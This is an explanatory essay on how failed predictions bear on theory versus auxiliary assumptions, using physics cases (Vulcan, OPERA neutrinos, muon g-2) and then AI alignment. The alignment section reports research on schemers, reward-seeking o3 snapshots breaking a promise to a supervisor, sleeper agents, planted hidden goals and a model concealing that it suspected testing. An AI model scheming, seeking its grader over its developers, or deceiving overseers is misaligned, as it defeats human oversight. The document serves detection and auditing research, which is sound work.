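Dorling's method shows how a failed search should change a reasonable astronomer's beliefs. We can use his numbers for the Moon, 0.9 for T, 0.6 for A and 1/50 for r, and assume that the search had a 95% chance of finding any hidden matter.

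| Stage | Probability of T | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| After the anomaly | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| After the failed search | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| After general relativity (r = 1) | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The failed search hardly lowers the probability of T. An astronomer who knows of no theory that works without the hidden matter goes on believing in it. Setting r to 1 exaggerates, because it gives Einstein's theory all the probability not given to T, but even r = 1/2 would lower the probability of T to 0.36. On these numbers, Dorling's method gives the wrong answer from 1859 until 1915. By Lakatos's standards, the Vulcan repair was failing much sooner, since its main new prediction had not come true, but he too would have let astronomers keep Newton's theory until a better one appeared.

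They could also have changed T. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would account for Mercury's extra motion. The same change would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 seconds of arc per century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

Percival Lowell thought that small irregularities remained in the orbits of the outer planets, and he also predicted an unseen planet, this one beyond Neptune. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about 6 degrees from the predicted place, which seemed to repeat Le Verrier's success. But after Pluto's moon Charon was discovered in 1978, astronomers could work out Pluto's mass, and it was far too small to disturb Uranus. The irregularities disappeared once astronomers had a better figure for Neptune's mass, from Voyager 2's visit in 1989. Adding a planet was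 therefore the wrong repair, even though it had predicted something new that an observer then found.

### The OPERA neutrinos

OPERA, a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent through 730 kilometres of rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover the distance in 2.44 milliseconds. In September 2011, the first version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from the apparatus was 7.4, so the effect was six times the combined uncertainty of about 10. T is the claim that neutrinos can't travel faster than light, and A is the assumption that the physicists had the times and the distance right.

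CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds. Any proton in a burst might have produced the neutrino OPERA detected, so the physicists couldn't tell when a particular neutrino had set out. Instead, they recorded how the strength of each burst varied, added up the patterns, and found the time shift that best matched them to about 15,000 arrivals. This required clocks in two countries to agree within a few nanoseconds.

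The collaboration had checked a great deal before the announcement, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) set out in the same paper, which they revised in 2012:

- Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond.
- The Swiss metrology institute had calibrated the equipment that linked the clocks in 2008. In 2011 its German counterpart checked the link with a portable device and found an offset of only 2.3 nanoseconds.
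- Physicists had measured cable delays in two ways, by sending signals in both directions and by carrying an atomic clock from one end to the other. The two methods agreed within 1 nanosecond.
- The early arrival did not depend detectably on the time of day, the season or the strength of the beam.

The OPERA team had used most of Franklin's strategies. Their result also had weak support from an earlier American experiment, MINOS, which had measured a neutrino speed 51 ± 29 parts per million above that of light. OPERA's excess was 25 parts per million.

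The evidence for T was much stronger. In 1987 detectors picked up neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival time showed that they had travelled at the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion. At OPERA's speed they would have arrived about four years before the light. A rival theory could fit both results if the excess speed grew with energy, because OPERA's neutrinos had well over a thousand times as much energy as those from the star. But OPERA found no dependence on energy in its own data. *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino* (2012) mentions that some theories with extra dimensions allow neutrinos to seem faster than light, so r was small but not zero.

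Suppose a physicist gave T a probability of 0.999 and put r at 1/100. Dorling's formula then brings T down to one half only if the prior odds in favor of A were about 100,000 to 1. No one could claim such high odds for a timing system with so many parts, however carefully the collaboration had measured each one. The physicist could therefore use the calculation to reject A at once, but not to identify which part of A is false.

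The collaboration asked others to examine the result and went on testing. In October and November 2011 CERN sent protons in bunches only 3 nanoseconds long, so that each neutrino could be timed separately. Twenty usable events were again about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but the new run used the same clocks and cables as before.

In December the physicists measured the delay in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time down to the detector, and found it about 73 nanoseconds longer than the 40,996 they had measured in 2006 and 2007. By February they had found the cause, a badly connected optical cable. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to respond, OPERA's clock ran late, and each neutrino seemed to arrive early. They also found that an oscillator in the clock ran slightly fast, which made the neutrinos seem later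 and hid part of the error. When CERN announced the two possible faults, it could not yet say whether the anomaly would grow or shrink (*CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, reprinted in Physics Today, 2012). With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 7.4 from statistics and about 8 from the apparatus.

Records of muons produced by cosmic rays showed when the cable had gone wrong. A few of these muons travel almost horizontally through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The difference between the times that the two detectors recorded jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The calibration of the fibre had been correct, but it was out of date before the collaboration took any of the data on neutrino speed. This check requires no assumption about how fast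 neutrinos travel, and much of the data for it already existed when OPERA announced its result.

The cosmic rays also show what Lakatos's demand for new predictions adds. Claiming only that there must be a timing error somewhere would have predicted nothing, but the claim that this cable delayed the clock by 73 nanoseconds implied that an independent detector should show a jump of that size, and it did.

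Other groups meanwhile measured the neutrinos' speed. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had detected seven neutrinos from the short bunches of 2011. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0. CERN ran short bunches again in May 2012. Borexino found an early arrival of 0.8 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives 0.1 nanoseconds for 25 neutrinos, with an uncertainty of about 2.5. *Measurement of the velocity of neutrinos from the CNGS beam* (2012), from LVD, reports that 48 neutrinos travelled at the speed of light to within 4 parts per million. On 8 June, CERN announced in an update to *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*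 that all four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, had now measured speeds consistent with that of light.

Physicists who preferred T in September 2011 were right, and Dorling's method explains why they could be confident before anyone had found the faulty cable. Mayo would have had them wait for evidence of a particular fault, which took five months and had no drawback except the delay. Franklin's strategies, used as a checklist, would have given the wrong answer. However, the strategy still missing in September was independent confirmation, and it later exposed the error.

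### The muon's magnetic moment

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g gives its strength as a magnet relative to its spin. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise g by about a tenth of 1 percent, and physicists record the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Every kind of particle contributes, including any that nobody has discovered. T is the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and all the forces except gravity.

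To measure a, physicists send muons round a magnetic ring. If g were exactly 2, a muon's spin would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. In fact the spin turns slightly faster, and

difference in rate = a × (charge ÷ mass) × magnetic field

so the experiment needs the difference in rate and the strength of the field. An experiment at Brookhaven in New York found a value of a more than three standard deviations above the prediction. The first result from Fermilab near Chicago, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), lay 3.3 standard deviations above it and agreed with Brookhaven's. Together the two experiments brought the discrepancy to 4.2.

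*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported Fermilab's final value in June 2025. Averaged with Brookhaven's, it gives 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in units of 10⁻¹¹, used from here on. The measured value had hardly changed in two decades.

The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) describes the team's checks. The team calibrated the magnetic field against the behaviour of protons in a water sample, and analysed the data blind. For the later runs it changed how it controlled the beam, which cut both the beam's oscillations and the loss of muons to about a fifth, and the result stayed the same. The team also found mistakes in its earlier work, including a wrong sign in one correction. Correcting them moved one earlier result by 98 parts per billion, or about 11 units, which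 is far too little to matter to the conflict.

The weak point was in the prediction. Some of the short-lived particles consist of quarks, and the force between quarks is too strong for the usual methods of calculation. Until recently theorists inferred these particles' contribution to the prediction from experiments that collide electrons with positrons and count the particles that come out. Lattice QCD instead uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for quarks on a grid of points in space and time. It was too imprecise to help until 2020, when the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) obtained a figure with an uncertainty below 1 percent. This was well above the collider figure and close to the value needed to match the muon experiments.

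Then the collider experiments came into conflict. CMD-3, in Novosibirsk, measured how often collisions produce a pair of pions, the most important process for the muon, and found a higher rate than earlier experiments had. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), an international group of theorists updated its recommendation. The group judged that the collider results could no longer be meaningfully combined, and used an average of lattice calculations instead. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the old figure as 6,931 ± 40 and the new one as 7,132 ± 61. The prediction rose to 116,592,033 ± 62, which leaves a gap of 38 ± 63 between theory and measurement.

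Putting the old figure back into the 2025 prediction raises the gap to 239, more than five times its uncertainty. The new prediction is also less precise, which makes a conflict harder to see. But with the new uncertainty of 63, a gap of 239 would still be nearly four standard deviations, so most of the improvement in agreement comes from the change in the figure itself.

Before this, T had many rivals. Theorists had been attributing the discrepancy to new particles since 2001, and *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) cites proposals based on supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a heavier partner. In most such theories the effect on a shrinks with the square of the new particle's mass, so a theorist can choose a mass that fits almost any excess. These rivals could accommodate the anomaly, but few predicted its size.

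That makes r hard to estimate. Suppose r was 1/2, and a physicist in 2021 gave a probability of 0.9 both to T and to A, the assumption that the collider figure and the muon experiments were right. The anomaly lowers the probability of T to 0.62 and that of A to 0.31. A second physicist who began with 0.99 for T and 0.9 for A would end with 0.95 and 0.04. Both physicists favour T, but only the second could be at all confident in it, and the difference comes entirely from their prior beliefs.

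The lattice repair did predict something new. If the higher figure is right, the older collider experiments must have missed some of the particles, and better ones should find more. CMD-3 was the first to find more. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau et al., November 2026) then reported a new analysis from the BaBar experiment in California. BaBar's 2009 analysis identified pions and muons one by one, whereas the new one separates them statistically by the angles at which they fly off. As a check, the group compared the number of muon pairs with a reliable theoretical prediction and found a ratio of 0.992 ± 0.007. The contribution from pion pairs was 5,259 ± 52, compared with 5,133 ± 38 in 2009. Where the experiments overlap, the new result agrees with CMD-3 but is 4.2 standard deviations above the result from KLOE in Italy and 3.0 above that from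 BESIII in China.

Other theorists have tested the repair without using the muon measurement. Groups at Mainz and in the RBC/UKQCD collaboration confirmed BMW's figure with their own calculations. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, describe a later calculation in which the team kept its data multiplied by unknown random numbers until the analysis was final. As with the 17-keV neutrino, everyone knew what number to hope for. Less than 5 percent of the result comes from collider data, in a range where the experiments agree. The prediction differs from the measured value by half a standard deviation. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller, related contribution and found that it differed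 by 4.6 standard deviations from the figure based on collider data excluding CMD-3.

The conflict with the Standard Model has disappeared at the present precision, but nobody has explained why KLOE and BESIII found fewer pions. Aguillard and colleagues therefore think physicists must resolve the disagreement between collider data and lattice calculations before they can make a firm comparison with theory.

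### How the four questions did

The table gives the answers as people could have given them before the outcome, and then what happened.

| | Uranus, 1846 | Mercury, 1859 | OPERA, September 2011 | Muon, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did rivals explain the anomaly? | No | No | Hardly | Yes, by adjusting a mass |
| Had anyone calibrated the instrument? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one fibre not since 2007 | Yes |
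| Did the repair predict anything new? | Yes, a planet | Yes, a planet | No, since nobody had found a fault | Yes, more pions in collisions |
| Could anyone test A on its own? | Yes, in one night | Only in part | Yes, within months | Yes, over several years |
| What happened to the prediction? | Galle found the planet | Nobody found the planet | Cosmic rays confirmed the cable fault once physicists had found it | Two experiments confirmed it and two disagree |
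| What was wrong? | A: there was another planet | T | A: a cable and a clock | Very probably A: the collider figure |

Calibration does not distinguish between the cases. The only instrument at fault was OPERA's, and it had passed an impressive series of checks. Asking when each part was last calibrated would have been more useful. In the other three cases, sound measurements did not show that T was false, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about unseen planets or about quarks.

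Asking about rivals gave the right answer for Uranus and OPERA but the wrong one for Mercury. It also helps explain why physicists disagreed about the muon for so long. The failure over Mercury is more worrying because nobody could have foreseen it at the time. The rivals astronomers knew of did explain Mercury's anomaly badly, but the same had been true of the Moon's acceleration, where blaming A was correct.

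Knowing that a repair predicts something new is little help until someone has tested the prediction. The results of those tests favoured the right choice in all four cases, though Pluto would have been an exception if it had been included. Separate tests of A were the most reliable guide, but they differed greatly in how much they could exclude. One night's observing found Neptune, while fifty years of searching near the Sun could not rule out a cloud of small bodies.

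Four cases are too few to establish much. Tossing a coin would get all four right one time in sixteen. The cases are also not a random sample. If someone at Gran Sasso had checked the cable in August 2011, the collaboration would have had no anomaly to announce, and philosophers would not discuss it. Laboratories find faults like this all the time and seldom publish them. Famous cases therefore include too few ordinary mistakes and too many discoveries, so we can't use the proportions in the table to estimate how often A is to blame.

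Hindsight also affects how we describe A. In September 2011 physicists would have written "the timing system is accurate to about 10 nanoseconds", and they had good evidence for it. Nobody would have listed "the optical cable is properly connected" as a separate assumption, although A is much easier to doubt when stated that way. In the case of Prout's hypothesis, describing A as accurate measurement also hides the main fault. The muon's column may need rewriting too. If later experiments agree with KLOE and BESIII, the lattice calculations will become the doubtful assumption, and people will wonder why physicists trusted them so readily in 2025.

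## Selection arguments and interpretability evidence as theory and data

Developers build a modern AI system as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure changes those numbers until the network does well on its training tasks, and nobody writes the system's goals into its code. To learn what goals the system has, if any, researchers can use a selection argument, in which they infer what goals it probably has from how it was trained. They can also use interpretability evidence, which consists of findings about the network's internal workings.

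Suppose researchers conclude from a selection argument that a system aims to please whatever grades it (T), and assume that an interpretability tool would reveal such an aim (A). If the tool reveals no such aim (E), at least one of T and A is false. Unlike the cases from physics, this one has no known answer to check against.

### How training selects behaviour

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model that judges answers.

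The same equation describes this process and natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived for language models a formula that George Price had published for evolution in 1970. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, for instance 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. As long as each answer keeps its trait score,

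change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

Suppose 40 of 100 answers flatter the user, and 30 of these are correct, compared with 20 of the other 60. The reward depends only on correctness, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share of flattering answers then rises from 40 to 44 percent (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 44), because they are correct more often.

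Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and again only correct answers earned reward. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time (25 percent is what guessing achieves), wrong hints had almost no effect. The formula accounted for the final change to within 3.3 percentage points. Soubki and colleagues compare such traits to the long tail of the widowbird, which accompanies fitness without causing it. The comparison is loose, because following a correct hint does raise the score.

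If the hints are right 90 percent of the time, a model that copies them scores nearly as well as one that has learned arithmetic. In a better-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other. Every selection argument therefore needs a premise about what else decides between goals that score equally well.

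### Carlsmith's counting argument

The most alarming of these goals belong to schemers, systems that pretend to share their trainers' aims in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how likely they are in *Scheming AIs* (2023). For a system to scheme, it must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the task in front of it, and conclude that scoring well now will help it achieve that goal later. Carlsmith states the counting argument for expecting such systems roughly as follows:

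1. A model that scores well because it wants what its trainers want, or because it wants reward, needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well now.
3. So there are many more schemers that score well than other models that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a weaker conclusion. Since there seem to be many ways to be a schemer and score well, he thought the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for systems that are capable of it and that developers train with ordinary methods to pursue goals.

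The argument needs several auxiliary assumptions. Training has to give models long-term goals. Scheming has to work, meaning that scoring well protects a model's goal from later training. A schemer also has to work out that it should perform well in training, and this extra reasoning must not be such a handicap that simpler models outperform it. Finally, the chance that training produces a given kind of goal must be roughly proportional to the number of possible goals of that kind.

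In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the assumption about proportions by pointing out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has learned to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs could label 1,000 new ones in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and fewer than one in a billion of those ways gets even 60 percent right. By this reasoning, the network should do no better than chance on the new photographs, but such networks do very well.

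Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied that this counts the wrong things. Simple rules correspond to many more settings of a network's numbers than complicated ones do, so anyone who counts settings will correctly expect networks to generalise. This defends counting as a method but removes most of the support for the argument, because a conclusion about schemers now requires showing that scheming takes up more of the possible settings than honesty does, and nobody knows how to measure that. Carnap's result for his three objects likewise depended on which possibilities he treated as equally probable.

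Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains anything like a slot that training fills with a goal. If "goal" is only our summary of many learned habits, there may be no definite goals to count.

The simplicity argument is meant to supply the missing measure. It assumes that training favours simple solutions and that a schemer's goal can be very simple, while "do what the developers meant" is complicated. Carlsmith himself gave this argument little weight, because a capable model will already have the complicated concept and only needs to point to it. Picking one concept out of a billion takes about 30 bits of information. A network with a hundred billion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 trillion bits, so a difference of a few bits between goals could easily be outweighed by everything else that affects the outcome.

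### Motives that survive selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, avoid counting in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They treat a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, such as motives and habits, that each influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. They then ask which motives would gain the most influence.

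One possibility is a desire for reward, or for whatever else leads training to keep a pattern. A second is scheming, in which an AI has a long-term goal and sees that it must first score well to achieve it. A third is a set of narrower drives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. All three can come close to the highest possible score, so the model doesn't predict which one training will produce without further assumptions about which patterns are present at the start and how large a disadvantage each carries.

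A small calculation shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose one pattern starts out a thousand times as influential as another, but each training step strengthens the weaker pattern by 1 percent more. After 1,000 steps, the initially weaker pattern has gained on the other by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and is now about 21 times as influential. If the two patterns score equally well, the ratio stays at a thousand to one however long training continues. Similarly, under Bayes's theorem, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves their odds unchanged.

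The calculation assumes that a pattern stays the same while its influence grows. But training may turn one pattern into another, for example by gradually extending a short-term aim into a long-term one. Mallen and Shlegeris also treat motives as separate enough to compete, which is the kind of claim that Belrose and Pope question.

### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that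 favours one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how far their code followed the grader's preferred style.

The reversal was essential because models tended to infer that everyone shared a preference when the documents described only one party's. A model aiming to please users therefore also adopted the style it inferred the grader liked.

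Before relying on the method, the team tested it on three models it had trained to please, respectively, the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four sets of tasks. It clearly identified the user-pleasing model on only one set, and on the other three that model sided slightly with the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of the user-pleasing model, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. But anyone can excuse a failed calibration this way, and the explanation would be more convincing if a better-trained version had passed.

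The main test used four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more often in conflicts that involved it. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The pattern changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The team then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

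| Snapshot of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late snapshot therefore broke its promise most often when it believed its developers wanted honesty but its grader did not.

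This result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but it doesn't show why the model does so. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer would also pass their test. The result also depends on the new auxiliary assumptions that the documents change the model's beliefs without otherwise changing its character, and that what they call a grader matches whatever the model has learned to respond to.

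Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests provided a further check, since the Apollo team had no part in making them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short tasks rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily than Kimi K2.5.

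vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may mean only that the documents did not work. It may equally mean that the o3 result depends on how OpenAI trained o3. With one run in favour and one small replication against, it is too early to call the effect general.

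Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, aims to replace verbal arguments about selection with measurements. It breaks down changes in a trait's frequency by the training pressures that cause them. This gives researchers more definite predictions to test than counting arguments did. One is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A simple case shows why this might happen. If developers divide 1,000 training steps equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets 10 steps of reinforcement, while a strategy that works on all of them gets 1,000.

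### What the tools for looking inside assume

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use as input. Interpretability researchers use four main kinds of tool to study what the activations represent and how they affect the output.

| Tool | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether, say, a statement is true | The network uses the information that the classifier finds, and the classifier also works on new cases |
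| Learned features | Train a second network to express the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list, then label the items | The network represents concepts as separate directions in its activations, and the labels are right |
| Intervention | Strengthen or remove a direction and see how the behaviour changes | The change affects only the intended concept |
| Translation into text | Train a model to describe the activations in words | The description reports what the activations contain and adds nothing |

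In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave when they saw a certain cue. They built a probe by comparing the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a case of misbehaviour above a normal case more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers cautioned that planted misbehaviour may stand out more clearly inside a network than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

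A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so researchers often combine probes with interventions. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found with probes that its model Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently when they are easy to cheat on. When Anthropic weakened the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Weakening a by-product of the computation would not have had this effect, though an intervention that damages the network more generally could also lower the reward.

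The second network used to learn features is usually a sparse autoencoder, which may learn tens of thousands of them. Most have no obvious name, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it represents, or have a language model guess. Two people can agree on exactly when a feature is active and still disagree about whether it represents deception or fiction about deceivers.

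Translating activations into text removes much of this work, but introduces a different risk, that the text may be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but not that every sentence is true, because nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions. The writer is also a capable language model, and could fill gaps with whatever is plausible in context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool showed cases in which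 the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

A simpler tool of the same general kind, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts present in a network's middle layers. To build it, researchers average how the output responds to small changes at many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding those positions, and it also filters out spurious words afterwards. This makes the readings more useful, but deciding which readings are spurious requires some idea of what a sensible one looks like.

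### Audits of models with planted goals

AI researchers can plant a known signal, as Freedman's group did with carbon-14, by training a model to have a secret goal and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of the models that grade answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a language model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of satisfying its graders' biases and not just 47 habits.

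Four teams that did not know the goal had three days to investigate. Three of them had access to the network itself and its training data. All three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches through the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The result is encouraging but only weakly constrains the miss rate, m. Even if each team had only a 37 percent chance of finding this goal, all three would succeed about one time in twenty. The teams with access to the network also had the training data, which openly described the biases, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Anthropic asked the teams to look for a problem in a model that had one, so the exercise could not measure the false-alarm rate, f.

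Later audits replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made many more trials possible. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent found the same model's goal in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the figure to 42 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents did better on such an audit with text descriptions of activations than with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without the training data.

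Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues broadened the test in *AuditBench* (2026) to 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. All the models deny the behaviour when asked. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and read the replies. Several tools that had worked well in isolation did not help the agent at all. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, so how often auditors find a planted goal depends on how it was planted. A goal that arose during months of ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than any of these, and nobody yet has a confirmed example for comparison.

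### Controls with random networks

To estimate f, researchers need cases where they know there is nothing to find. A network with random numbers in place of trained ones is an extreme example, because it has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues used such networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test methods that highlight the parts of a picture on which an image classifier supposedly relies. Some popular methods produced much the same highlights after the researchers scrambled the classifier, because they were mostly tracing edges in the picture.

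Thomas Heap and colleagues did the same for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and predicted from the description where the feature would be active. Features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the ordinary models.

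Part of this has an innocent explanation. The word "dog" produces its own pattern of activations even in a random network, so a feature that responds to "dog" picks out a real pattern. But the random network does nothing useful with it. A high score on this test therefore shows that someone can describe a feature, but not whether training put it there or whether it affects behaviour.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the network. Autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used them to change a model's behaviour. In an artificial test with known features, trained autoencoders reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 percent of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore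 poor evidence that a tool has found the network's own concepts. This is also a reason for caution about text descriptions that researchers judge by reconstruction.

Probes need a different control, because a flexible classifier can learn almost any labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the probe on arbitrary labels, one assigned to each word. In their 2019 experiments, a simple probe and a more flexible one both identified about 97 percent of parts of speech correctly. On the arbitrary labels, the simple probe scored about 71 percent and the flexible one about 93, so the flexible probe's success on parts of speech showed very little about the network.

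None of these controls gives f for the question at hand. A random network has no goals, but it also lacks almost everything else that might set off a false alarm. A better control would be a normal, capable model known to be harmless, but no one can yet certify that a model is harmless.

### How far researchers trust the tools

The leading teams have lowered their ambitions for interpretability while using it more. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that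 could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

Part of the reason is that other evidence may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to examine the internals of its models when it investigates incidents, since these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

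Tools that translate activations into text have proved practical, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on them while customers use its models. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence and uses them alongside other evidence, as a doctor uses a test with an uncertain error rate.

### Where theory and data overlap

Someone who reports that a deception feature was active is accepting a theory about how networks represent concepts, much as Duhem's physicist accepts a theory of the galvanometer. The theory about networks is much newer, and the random-network results show that some of the usual evidence for it is weak.

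Selection arguments now rest partly on measurements from inside networks. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps and applied Price's formula to 15 of the 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in it. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The formula's estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. These estimates were not forecasts, because the formula requires knowing how each training step altered the probabilities.

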